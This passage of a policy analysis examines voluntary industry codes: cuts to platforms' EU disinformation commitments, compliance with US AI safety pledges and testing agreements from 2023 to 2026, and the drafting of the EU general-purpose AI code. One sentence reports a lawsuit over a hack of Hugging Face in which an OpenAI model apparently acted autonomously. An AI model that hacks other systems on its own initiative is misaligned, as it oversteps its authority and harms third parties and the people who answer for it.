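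The fact-checkers' main complaint was that they couldn't see what happened to their work. Platforms rarely told them whether they had attached a warning to a false post or shown it to fewer people, or by how much its audience had shrunk. One respondent praised Meta's programme but found it hard to keep a team together on yearly contracts. Botan concludes that the cooperation is largely symbolic, but the work could be changing what users see without the fact-checkers knowing. The survey supports the narrower claim that fact-checkers cannot tell how much effect they have.

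Many fact-checking organisations also depend on platforms for money. That could make them reluctant to criticise a company that funds them, or eager for the law to secure the funding. Their survey answers still have some value, but they cannot replace data on what users saw.

### The cuts of January 2025

The signatories had planned from the start to turn the disinformation code into an endorsed code under the DSA. As the endorsement approached, the platforms reviewed the measures they had accepted in 2022. Their new lists of measures, which the Commission published on 22 January 2025, were much shorter.

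Democracy Reporting International, a campaign group that has signed the code, compared the old and new lists for eleven services. It counted the 128 measures, plus four commitments that have no separate measures, so a service could subscribe to at most 132 items. The table follows the group's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation*.

| Service | Subscriptions in 2022 | Subscriptions in 2025 | Change |
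|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Advertising | 49 | 21 | −57% |
| Bing Search | 75 | 33 | −56% |
| LinkedIn | 99 | 47 | −53% |
| Google Advertising | 69 | 42 | −39% |
| TikTok | 114 | 72 | −37% |
| YouTube | 77 | 58 | −25% |
| Google Search | 70 | 55 | −21% |
| Instagram | 113 | 96 | −15% |
| Facebook | 112 | 96 | −14% |
| WhatsApp | 33 | 30 | −9% |
| Messenger | 34 | 31 | −9% |
| Total | 845 | 581 | −31% |

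An earlier presentation, Democracy Reporting International's *Analysis of CoP Commitments*, lists 79 subscriptions for Google Advertising in 2022. That figure seems to be an error, because it includes 23 measures from a section that has only 13. Correcting it barely changes the total fall.

The count gives a promise to attend meetings the same weight as a promise to pay fact-checkers, and a measure dropped by LinkedIn the same weight as one dropped by Facebook. This matters because three of the code's nine sections deal with running the code itself (reporting, a shared website and a joint task force), and the companies mostly kept those measures. In the other six sections, which deal with disinformation directly, the average service's subscriptions fell by 44%, from about 45 to 25.

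Including political advertising, by contrast, makes the fall larger. TikTok and Google Advertising each dropped all 24 of their measures on political advertising, saying they did not allow it. TikTok had already cited such a ban in its 2023 report, so dropping the measures may have changed little in practice. Google was preparing to stop taking political advertisements in the EU before new rules applied in October 2025. Without political advertising, the fall in the sections on disinformation is still about 41%.

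Democracy Reporting International objected that a company that bans political advertisements still has to recognise them to block them, and should report how well it does so. It had found that political actors got around TikTok's ban during the Romanian elections. TikTok promised to try to keep publishing its enforcement figures, but as a voluntary extra.

Measures that support fact-checkers fell the most, by 64%. Google Search and YouTube dropped all of theirs, arguing they were not a "relevant, pertinent and practicable" way to reduce the risk of disinformation. Google mentioned other tools that help users judge whether information is accurate, but did not list them. LinkedIn and Bing also dropped all their fact-checking measures, arguing they were out of proportion to the services' risks. Yet in its 2024 risk assessment, LinkedIn had rated election misinformation as likely and potentially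 critical, and mentioned external fact-checkers as one of its defences.

Meta kept nearly all its fact-checking measures on Facebook and Instagram, even though Mark Zuckerberg had announced on 7 January that Meta would end its fact-checking programme in the United States. But Meta noted that it would keep the measures under review as it introduced Community Notes, a system in which users write and rate corrections.

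TikTok kept some of its fact-checking measures "on the condition that other signatories providing similar services do likewise." Brau and Carraro's minimum participation rule uses such a condition to help an agreement start, but here it could help the agreement collapse, because TikTok could drop its measures without breaking any promise if Meta dropped its own.

All the platforms that had accepted Commitment 27, on the independent body for vetting researchers, dropped it. EDMO had rated three of the four companies low on the commitment and given TikTok a partial rating. The platforms may also have thought the body unnecessary, since the DSA makes national regulators responsible for vetting researchers. However, EDMO had already begun preparing to set up the body.

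### Audits, politics and cost

The timing suggests that the companies were reacting to the code's new legal role. The European Commission said that from 1 July 2025, independent auditors would check every year whether the largest platforms had kept the commitments they accepted. If the auditors found a failing and recommended a remedy, the company would have a month to respond. Before July 2025, a company could accept a measure, report on it poorly for years and face little more than criticism.

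LinkedIn cited "auditing challenges" when it dropped several measures for users, and complained that terms such as "media literacy" were too vague. Democracy Reporting International finds this argument weak, because the code sets out specific figures to report, while the DSA's duties are much more general. But breaches of specific commitments are also easier to prove. An auditor can check whether a company helped to pay for a vetting body, while deciding whether its overall response to disinformation is proportionate takes judgement, and a company may prefer to argue about that.

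If companies feared audits, they should have dropped the measures they were keeping least well, but they did so only in part. In Mündges and Park's study of the 2023 reports, answers on researchers and fact-checkers scored lowest, at 1.6 and 1.7, and those sections later lost more than half their subscriptions. But the companies had also left gaps in 94% of the figures on fake accounts and similar manipulation, and they cut their subscriptions to that section by only 11%. In EDMO's evaluation, no company's work with fact-checkers was rated higher than Google's, yet Google dropped all of those measures.

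Donald Trump returned to office two days before the Commission published the lists, and Democracy Reporting International expected his administration to press for weaker digital rules, especially in the EU. Political pressure fits the heavy losses in fact-checking, which Zuckerberg had publicly attacked, but it fits the differences between companies less well. Across all its services, Meta cut its subscriptions by 13%, less than Google's 28%, TikTok's 37% or Microsoft's 55%.

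Cost is harder to assess as a motive, because none of the explanations that Democracy Reporting International quotes mentions money. Paying fact-checkers and funding research is expensive, and the companies cut heavily in both areas. Microsoft Advertising also withdrew from a commitment to fund and staff the code adequately. But if saving money had been the main aim, the companies would also have had reason to make these cuts in 2023 or 2024. The approaching audits gave them a deadline for deciding which commitments to keep.

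The hate speech code is the best available test of all three explanations. It gained the same legal status about five months before the disinformation code did, its signatories faced the same political climate, and moderating hate speech also costs money. Yet none of its members left, and X signed it less than two years after leaving the disinformation code. Legal backing alone therefore doesn't drive companies out, and X was willing to join at least one code that auditors would check.

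Two differences probably explain the contrast. Platforms have to deal with illegal hate speech whether or not they sign, and most had long met the code's basic standard on speed. The companies also spent more than a year renegotiating the hate speech code before they signed it as a whole. Any concessions they won would be in the text and would not show up in a count of signatories. The text of the disinformation code stayed largely the same, so companies that wanted to do less had to drop individual measures in public.

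X's exit from the disinformation code is better explained by its change of ownership than by a fear of audits. The company had already stopped taking the code seriously when it submitted its empty report, well before it could be audited. The approaching DSA may have affected when X left, since staying would soon have meant defending a record it had no intention of improving.

Meta announced the end of professional fact-checking in the United States, where no law comparable to the DSA applied, but kept nearly all its fact-checking commitments in the EU. Botan argues that the DSA sustains these arrangements in Europe. This is plausible because Meta's owner and its general views on fact-checking were the same in both places. But Meta had also chosen to begin with the United States and explicitly reserved the right to change its European commitments later.

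## AI safety commitments without a statute behind them, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, AI developers have made safety promises to the US government that no federal statute requires or enforces, so a company can refuse to make a promise or break one without violating the law.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 the Biden administration secured eight commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and published them in a three-page document. The companies promised to test models for dangerous abilities before release, share information about risks, and protect their model weights, the numbers that let anyone who copies them run a trained model. They also promised to reward outsiders who found flaws, help people recognise AI-made images and sound, report on what their models could and couldn't do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems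 such as cancer and climate change.

Some of the commitments called for outside oversight. But when the companies signed, the reporters O'Brien and Miller noted that the text did not specify who would audit the companies or hold them accountable.

Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024. Elon Musk's xAI was not among the 16. The July 2023 text covered only models more powerful than any already released, so it would have required almost nothing of a company that never caught up with the leaders. For the September group, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signatory's own best one. The arrival of new members therefore led the White House to close a gap in the code, although new members usually raise the worry that a code will become weaker.

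The commitments were to last until regulation covered the same issues. The government set up no way to monitor them in the meantime, so the first check came from a magazine, MIT Technology Review. A year after the seven original companies signed, it asked them what they had done, and all except Inflection replied.

### How the companies scored

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked compliance much more systematically in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each quoted from the text. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies, using only material the companies had published by the end of 2024. They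 agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

| Signed | Company scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon 67%, Meta 67%, Inflection 37% | 69% |
| September 2023 | IBM 53%, Adobe 50%, Nvidia 50%, Salesforce 50%, Cohere 43%, Palantir 37%, Scale AI 37%, Stability AI 37% | 45% |
| July 2024 | Apple 13% | 13% |

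The study prints 36.7% for Adobe, but its averages only work if Adobe scored 50%. The average for all 16 companies was 53%.

Early signatories scored higher, as early joiners did in the American electricity programme. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July signatories were already closer to meeting the commitments, which would be a selection effect. The date of signing may matter less than the averages suggest. Apart from Inflection, the July signatories are the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, and they average 74%. Inflection signed the same day but scored below the September average. Large developers also have more staff to write the safety reports and technical papers that earned points.

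Companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of the 16 scored zero and none met all three indicators, for an average of 17%. The study also gives this average as 22.9%, which is impossible if only five companies scored above zero and each met at most two indicators. Companies averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and eight scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for every type of risk the text named, and no company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI.

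A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, so a company could have met the others without disclosing it. Private compliance is a reasonable defence for a zero on weight security, because too much detail could help a thief, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each described some of their precautions. The defence is weak for rewards, since outsiders can't respond to an offer they haven't heard of.

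Other features of the scoring also made companies look better. Eight companies received full marks on the four indicators for labelling AI-made images and sound, worth 13 percentage points of the total, because they made no models that produce either. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a constructive step even if the company did something that contradicted it. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children by working with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

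The scores also lack a baseline. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, for instance, but they already had commercial reasons to do so. The study therefore shows how much companies disclosed about their conduct, but very little about whether signing changed it. Wang and colleagues recommend that future signatories report after about six months on what they did for each commitment, partly so that outsiders can judge whether signing had an effect.

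### Canada and Seoul

Canada's government wrote a voluntary code for advanced generative AI and published it in September 2023, after a short consultation. The first signatories were mainly Canadian companies, including Cohere, BlackBerry and Telus. OpenAI, Google and Meta were not among them, and the head of Shopify, one of Canada's largest technology companies, publicly refused to support the code. The code carried no penalties and assigned no public body to check compliance. The government intended it to serve until a law, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, took effect, but that bill lapsed in January 2025 when the parliamentary session ended.

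The British and South Korean governments obtained the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed at first and four joined later. The signatories included Zhipu AI from China, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Mistral from France, but the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign. Each company agreed to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. Each also agreed to publish a framework covering both points before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

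Each signatory thus set its own limits, as members of Responsible Care had set their own goals. But outsiders can easily check whether a company has met a publication deadline. At the end of 2025, the evaluation organisation METR counted twelve of the 20 signatories with published frameworks. xAI had only a draft ready for the Paris summit, missed its own deadline for a revised version, and published one in August 2025.

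A company can also change its framework after publishing it. In April 2025 OpenAI added a provision that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge not to train more powerful models unless it had adequate safeguards ready, arguing that it made little sense to be bound alone while competitors moved ahead. TikTok had attached a similar condition to its fact-checking commitments in the EU. Such conditions protect a company from being put at a disadvantage by less careful competitors, but they also allow one company's conduct to weaken the commitments of the rest.

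### Federal testing and Meta's holdout

A government that tests a model directly doesn't have to rely on what the developer publishes. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to federal testing in August 2024, according to MeriTalk. Because of these agreements, they were the only companies to receive the White House study's point for sharing information with government. The Trump administration later renegotiated the agreements to fit its own priorities and renamed the testing body the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

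On 5 May 2026 the center added testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can find out what a model can do as well as what it refuses to do. The announcement mentions voluntary product improvements but no power to block a release.

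That same month the White House was preparing an executive order to create some oversight of powerful new models. Semafor reported that Musk, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks persuaded the White House to call it off, while OpenAI supported the order. OpenAI was already submitting its models for testing, so wider oversight might have burdened it less than its rivals. But Musk's xAI had also just signed a testing agreement, so a company's willingness to sign a voluntary agreement does not reliably show whether it would support a broader measure.

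Trump signed a milder order on 2 June. It cut the voluntary review period from 90 days to 30, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). Developers could offer their most capable models to the government for that period before giving them to trusted partners. The Next Web pointed out that a company racing to release a product could opt out.

By late June, Meta was the only major American developer that had not agreed to federal reviews, according to a New York Times report summarised in *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026). The administration had been pressing the company by email. Meta said publicly, "We hope to sign the agreement soon" (Hale, 2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*).

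Each new agreement put more pressure on Meta by making its absence more conspicuous, much as Virginia Power had drawn criticism for staying out of the electricity programme. Had many companies refused, Meta's refusal would have attracted little notice. Officials had little other leverage because Meta was free to refuse. It is unclear whether Meta later signed a testing agreement.

The terms of federal review also became harder to judge. The administration finished a framework for testing models by its 1 August deadline but would not disclose what was in it or who had seen it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). Forlini (2026) reported that only a select group of companies would know the details. Smaller developers objected, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026).

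In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups urged Trump to publish the White House framework for testing AI models, but it was still secret the next day, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. If companies or officials name the participants in a secret scheme, outsiders can count them but can't tell whether participation requires much. A small developer that wasn't invited to see the text can't tell either, which makes it hard to decide whether to volunteer.

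### An accord drafted by the holdout's chief executive

On 29 September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) summarises press reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg came up with the idea and circulated the draft. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gathered support for it. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch where the others agreed the accord, but their companies did not sign.

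| Company | Federal testing agreement | September 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | August 2024 | Signed |
| Anthropic | August 2024 | Signed |
| Google | May 2026 | Signed |
| xAI | May 2026 | Signed |
| Microsoft | May 2026 | Did not sign |
| Meta | None by late June 2026 | Signed |
| Nvidia | None announced by 5 May 2026 | Signed |
| Amazon | None announced by 5 May 2026 | Did not sign |

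Signatories to the one-page accord agree to monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour, give staff enough authority to stop models from hacking into other systems, accept independent assessments, and have a board committee review progress. The accord had no penalties and, at first, no timeline. Trump called it "morally binding", Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

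Meta may have had good reason to prefer this text to federal testing, because under the accord each company hires its own auditor, whereas under a testing agreement government staff examine the model, sometimes without its safeguards. Zuckerberg described it as an accord "that the whole industry could come to", and a text written to suit every company tends to suit the most reluctant one, as Manzini and Mariotti's bargaining model predicts. But no public record shows that Meta or anyone else rejected a stricter draft. The absence of Microsoft and Amazon also shows that mild terms do not guarantee full participation.

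The threat of a federal law was weak. Duball reported that Trump continued to oppose legislation and that Congress was at an impasse. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological progress had made an earlier congressional report on AI obsolete. In Segerson and Miceli's model, even a small chance of legislation produces an agreement, but not a demanding one.

Lawsuits were a more immediate concern. OpenAI faced a class action over a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The plaintiffs argued that OpenAI was liable even though its AI had acted autonomously. Duball says the incident set off the latest push for safety. Responsible Care had also followed an accident, and in both cases the companies had reason to repair their reputations as well as to avoid a possible law.

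By early December the signatories had added some deadlines to the accord, agreeing to hire external auditors by 31 December and setting January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). These dates make it possible to check whether a company has at least started, but they do not settle how much an auditor may examine or publish. A company that chooses and pays its auditor has some influence over both.

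The government's testers also faced questions about their independence. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the federal testing center, by then renamed again, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. If that office also negotiates with the companies, it might use test results to bargain, or prefer not to publicise a bad result from a company whose cooperation it needs.

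### Who would have to join the proposals of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. Such an agreement would need every developer close to the limit. If one stayed out, it could overtake the others and win their customers while they waited. Developers further behind could stay out at first without undermining the agreement, but they would have time to catch up while the limits held back the leaders. The agreement would therefore need more members over time, and would soon have to include the leading Chinese companies. A minimum participation rule could reassure the first signatories.

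The same day, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced plans for a "Manchester Compact", in which countries would agree on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and independent checks. Britain intends to pursue it during its G20 presidency in 2027. The signatures of the United States and China would matter most, because their companies build most of the leading models, and dozens of signatures from countries without such companies could not replace them. The American government would also need its developers to cooperate or Congress to act, because companies can refuse its present arrangements.

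## Drafting the EU code under the threat of refusal, September 2024 to July 2025

While the EU code was still in draft, companies threatened not to sign it, and the drafters changed the text in their favour on several points they had objected to. The threat should have had little effect, since a company that refused to sign would still be subject to the AI Act, and it is hard to tell whether it caused the changes.

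### Who wrote the code

The AI Office organised the drafting process but left the writing to independent chairs and vice-chairs, whom it chose partly because they had no financial interest in the outcome. They included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. The 13 chairs and vice-chairs led four working groups on transparency and copyright, systemic risk assessment, technical safeguards, and how companies should organise their risk management.

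Work on the code began in September 2024, and about 1,000 stakeholders took part, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). The first draft appeared on 14 November and drew 354 written responses. The second followed on 19 December and drew another 336. The chairs had planned the third for mid-February 2025 but released it on 11 March. The final text came out on 10 July, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025) records, ten weeks after the Act's deadline of 2 May. COMMUNIA's *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) attributes the delay to stakeholders pushing back against the code.

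Companies that make general-purpose models had their own workshops with the chairs. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two campaign groups that oppose corporate lobbying, investigated these workshops through interviews with insiders and leaked lobby papers. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, published before the code was final, reports that the AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations to take part in the drafting, of which just over 30 were on the list for the provider workshops. The list included Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, and European developers such as Mistral.

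Everyone else attended large online meetings. Participants submitted questions in advance and voted for the ones they wanted the chairs to answer. During the meeting they could not unmute or type comments, only react with emojis. The European Commission had promised to share minutes of the provider workshops with all participants, but Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said it never did. The Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) presented workshops for civil society and for companies that build on other firms' models as a chance for "more targeted interactions". Civil society groups got theirs only after the third draft, and one participant recalled hearing there that only minor changes were still possible.

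Google made the opposite complaint, telling the Commission in a private meeting in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. Both complaints can be accurate, since developers made up less than a tenth of the approved organisations but could explain their objections directly to the people writing the text. There was also a practical case for hearing developers separately, because they would have to carry out the measures and knew most about their own testing. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain described the arrangement to Corporate Europe Observatory as a possible compromise, because the Act had not required the AI Office to include civil society.

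The Commission also paid the consultancies Wavestone and Intellera and the think tank CEPS to help run the process. All three had ties to model providers. Wavestone, for example, helped French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant, and CEPS's paying members included Apple, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Insiders said that the contractors reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters, which would have given the contractors some influence over what the chairs read. But Corporate Europe Observatory found no summary that favoured a client, and the public management scholar it consulted said that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest.

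The last stage of drafting was the least open, with the chairs finishing the text in private after comments on the third draft closed on 30 March. Paul Nemitz and Amin Oueslati wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025) that a small number of leading American companies had bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest version. Nemitz had recently retired from the Commission, where he had been the director responsible for fundamental rights, and Oueslati worked at The Future Society, a non-profit. Their article is an opinion piece and does not identify the companies or when they saw the text.

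### The threats not to sign

Meta attacked the second draft in a confidential lobby paper in early 2025, calling it "regulatory overreach". In early February, about a week before an AI summit in Paris, Meta and Google criticised the code publicly. Nemitz and Oueslati say Meta announced that month that it would not sign. But according to Corporate Europe Observatory, Meta's top lobbyist said it would not sign without significant changes, while Google only cast doubt on its own participation.

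A company that names conditions for signing is bargaining with the drafters, who have no reason to make concessions to a company that has definitely refused.

The Commission soon responded at the Paris summit, where Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, promised that the code would not create "any extra burden". The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned at the same summit that European regulation could "kill" AI. Also in February, the Trump administration threatened tariffs on governments that taxed or fined American technology companies. At the end of April the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission, calling the code excessively burdensome and pressing for a pause in implementing the Act, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's summary of a Bloomberg report.

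Meta and Google spoke out while the chairs were revising the second draft, so they could have influenced the third. The American letter arrived seven weeks after the third draft, so it could have affected only the final text.

Nemitz and Oueslati explain why the threat of refusal could work despite having so little legal force. They argue that some people in the EU had made the signatures of large technology companies "the currency of the Code's success", partly to appear friendly to innovation and partly to calm relations with Washington. Once officials measured the code by who signed it, a company could ask for something in return for its signature. A civil society representative similarly told Corporate Europe Observatory that the code would be "a joke" without the main providers, so the drafters wanted to give them "enough to get them to sign".

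Nemitz and Oueslati thought the Commission was underestimating its own position, because it could still give the code, or a stricter version of it, general validity even if no company signed. They also wrote that the Commission would have to propose other rules if the large companies stayed out, but Article 56 left that to the Commission's discretion.

They also warned against taking companies' objections at face value. Google once said it could not handle requests under Europe's "right to be forgotten", but it now removes hundreds of thousands of items a year. Carmakers have repeatedly protested against lower emission limits and then met them. Both examples concern binding rules, however, and European carmakers missed their target when it was only voluntary.

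### Four disputed points, draft by draft

Two documents recur throughout the drafts. A company's framework sets out how it manages systemic risks in general, and a model report explains to the AI Office why the risks of one model are acceptable. The table compares the last two drafts with the final text.

| Issue | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
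| Large-scale illegal discrimination | One of five risks that every signatory must assess | Moved to risks for "potential consideration" | Not on the mandatory list, but signatories must draw on it when they look for further risks |
| External evaluation before release | Only where a company cannot show that its model adds no new risk, or lacks the expertise to assess it | For all identified risks from November 2025, unless the model is as safe as an existing one | Kept with a similar exemption and no later start date, but limited to model evaluations |
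| Copyright checks on other parties' datasets | "copyright due diligence" | "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" | No commitment |
| Publication of frameworks and model reports | "At a minimum", publish both or similar documents | Publish "where necessary" | Publish summaries "if and insofar as necessary" |

### Discrimination leaves the mandatory list

*Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) listed five risks that every provider of a model with systemic risk would have to assess: large-scale cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, large-scale manipulation, loss of human oversight and large-scale illegal discrimination. Discrimination could arise on that scale if many organisations used the same biased model to make important decisions about people. Signatories would have to consider other risks, such as invasions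 of privacy, only when they looked for further systemic risks.

The chairs dropped discrimination from the mandatory list three months later. Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues' *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) would have required a company to assess discrimination only if the company could reasonably foresee that its model posed such a risk and if the risk was specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The chairs explained that they had focused the mandatory list on risks specific to those capabilities. They added that some of the risks they had left out were serious, but that other rules dealt with them better, including the Act's requirements for AI systems and EU law on data protection and online platforms.

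This reason has some basis in the Act, which defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Discrimination may not fit that definition, because a crude program for sorting job applications can discriminate as badly as an advanced one. But the definition also includes harm to fundamental rights, and the same chairs had included discrimination under it in December. The Act therefore allowed the change but did not clearly require it. The AI Office had also noted in the second draft that parts of the list might belong in its own guidelines, because "systemic risk" must mean the same thing for companies that don't sign the code as for those that do.

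Google and Microsoft had both argued for moving discrimination to the optional risks, using identical wording in papers they sent to national governments. Corporate Europe Observatory, the campaign group that obtained the papers, concludes that the two companies coordinated. That is likely, although both could have copied a trade association's text. National governments could have passed the request on, since their representatives met the chairs through the AI Board. But no published document shows that any did, and the fact that the change matches the request does not prove that the chairs made it for that reason.

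The final text restored part of what the third draft had removed. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) kept the list at four risks but changed how companies look for others. A signatory must now compile a list of possible risks under five headings, one of which is fundamental rights, drawing on examples that include discrimination, privacy and images of child sexual abuse. It must then analyse these risks and decide which are systemic. It can still conclude that discrimination is not a systemic risk of its model, but failing to foresee a problem is no longer a valid reason to leave the subject out.

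This change followed pressure from the other side. Eight current and former members of the European Parliament had told Virkkunen of their "great concern" about the third draft's treatment of these risks, and civil society groups had sent her an open letter. As with Google and Microsoft, the evidence that they influenced the final text is that it included part of what they had asked for.

### Outside evaluators before and after release

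Providers objected to letting outsiders test a model before its release, arguing that there were too few qualified evaluators, that the tests might be unnecessary, and that the requirement could become a system of official approval. Other stakeholders wanted mandatory testing. In the second draft, the chairs tried to satisfy both. A provider would need outside assessors for a risk only if it could not show that its model was no more dangerous than models already on the market, or if it lacked the expertise to judge the risk itself. It could disagree with the assessors' conclusions if it explained why.

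The third draft required outside assessment by default for every risk a company had identified, and tightened the conditions for an exemption. A company could exempt a model for being similar to an existing safe model only if the company expected no new ways for the model to cause harm, and the model scored no higher on relevant tests and had no additional capabilities. In return, the chairs postponed the requirement until November 2025 and let companies reject evaluators who would not protect trade secrets.

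This clause became stricter in March, a month after the public threats. In July, Samwald and colleagues tightened it by removing the later start date, but loosened it by limiting the duty to testing the model, where the third draft had covered the wider assessment of risk. They also let companies disregard minor gains in capability that add no material risk. If a company searches early, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and still finds no qualified evaluator, it can rely on its own tests, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable.

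The rules for research after release changed in a similar way. The second draft would have let outside researchers publish their findings 60 days after notifying the company. The third draft cut this to 30 days at most, and the final text set it at 30 business days, or about six weeks, with longer delays in exceptional cases. The final text also gives selected evaluators free access to a model's chain of thought, the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. But it exempts models similar to ones already judged safe, which the third draft did not do for this kind of research.

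### Copyright checks on other parties' data

AI companies collect much of their training data from the web with their own software, but they also use datasets compiled by others. Under the second draft, a company that acquired such a dataset would have had to seek assurances that the supplier had obtained the material lawfully, and check that these assurances were plausible. If they were not good enough, the company would have examined random samples from the dataset, but would not have had to check every work.

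Industry objected strongly to the copyright measures. BusinessEurope, a federation of employers' organisations, called copyright the "make or break" chapter of the code. Google and Microsoft argued that the measures would reverse the burden of proof by requiring companies to prove they had complied with the law before anyone had shown that they had broken it.

By the third draft, in March, signatories were only asked to make reasonable efforts to find out whether a data supplier's software had respected robots.txt, a file that specifies what automated visitors may copy from a website. Looking at the supplier's website could have been enough. The final code no longer contains any commitment on the matter, according to *Mining the copyright chapter of the GPAI code*, a commentary by the law firm Slaughter and May. Copyright law still applies to the data, but signatories no longer promise to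 ask suppliers how they obtained it.

### Publishing frameworks and model reports

Publication is the only one of the four points that the chairs loosened at every stage. In the notes to the second draft, they recorded that providers found publishing model reports too burdensome and thought the requirement went beyond the Act. The chairs therefore let companies remove sensitive commercial information or publish a shorter document, such as the system cards many developers already release with new models.

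In March the chairs limited publication to cases "where necessary to effectively enable assessment and mitigation of systemic risks", which they described as a better match with the Act. The final text keeps this condition, requires only summaries, and exempts models similar to ones already judged safe.

The providers were largely right about the law, because Articles 53 and 55 do not require companies to publish their risk assessments. The AI Office still receives the full framework and model reports. The chairs observed that companies already commonly published such documents, so the earlier requirement would have changed little at first. Its main value would have been to stop companies from publishing less later. A weaker duty to publish also makes independent monitoring harder, because outsiders have found most of the evidence about earlier AI commitments in what companies published.

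### Changes in the other direction

Other parts of the code became stricter while these four points were in dispute. The second draft would have required companies to keep records of serious incidents for 12 months. Stakeholders told the chairs that this was too short, so the third draft raised it to 36 months and the final text to five years. The second draft also left open how soon a company must report an incident. The third set deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm, and the final text kept them.

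Changes to the copyright chapter favoured both companies and rights holders. The second draft had asked for "reasonable and proportionate efforts" to ensure lawful access to protected works. The third replaced this with an unqualified promise not to get around technical barriers such as paywalls, and this remained in the final text. The promise covers fewer situations but is much easier to enforce. According to Slaughter and May, many of the last changes to the chapter favoured rights holders.

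A few changes are hard to classify. The second draft contained key performance indicators, such as the percentage of identified risks for which a company had defined an unacceptable level, with a target of 100%. The chairs removed them all in the third draft, explaining in several places that companies could have met the targets without achieving their purpose. For instance, a company could have reached 100% by identifying fewer risks. The objection is reasonable, but without common indicators the AI Office will find it harder to compare signatories.

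The chairs also changed how often companies must check their frameworks and what the check must cover. The second draft required a check every six months that covered whether the company had followed its framework. After providers complained about paperwork, the third draft made the check yearly and dropped the review of past compliance. The final text kept the yearly interval but restored that review, so companies must again record any failures to follow their framework and the reasons for them.

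### Three explanations

Corporate Europe Observatory and Nemitz and Oueslati believe that providers used their signatures as leverage to weaken the code. If so, the text should have moved towards the companies' positions after they threatened to stay out, and moved furthest where they objected most strongly. The providers say that the drafts exceeded the Act and the chairs corrected them. If they are right, the chairs should have cut the clauses with the least support in the Act, whatever the companies threatened. The chairs say they were trying to make the code clearer and more proportionate, avoid needless work and keep it within the Act. In that case, the changes should have gone in both directions, in response to comments from several groups.

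The first two explanations make different predictions about external evaluation and the check on datasets. Article 55 requires companies to evaluate their models but does not specify that outsiders must do it. The dataset check has a stronger basis in the Act, because Article 53 requires a policy for complying with copyright law and does not limit that policy to data a company collects itself. If the chairs had only been bringing the code back within the Act, external evaluation should have been more at risk than the dataset check. But the code kept external evaluation and dropped the dataset check.

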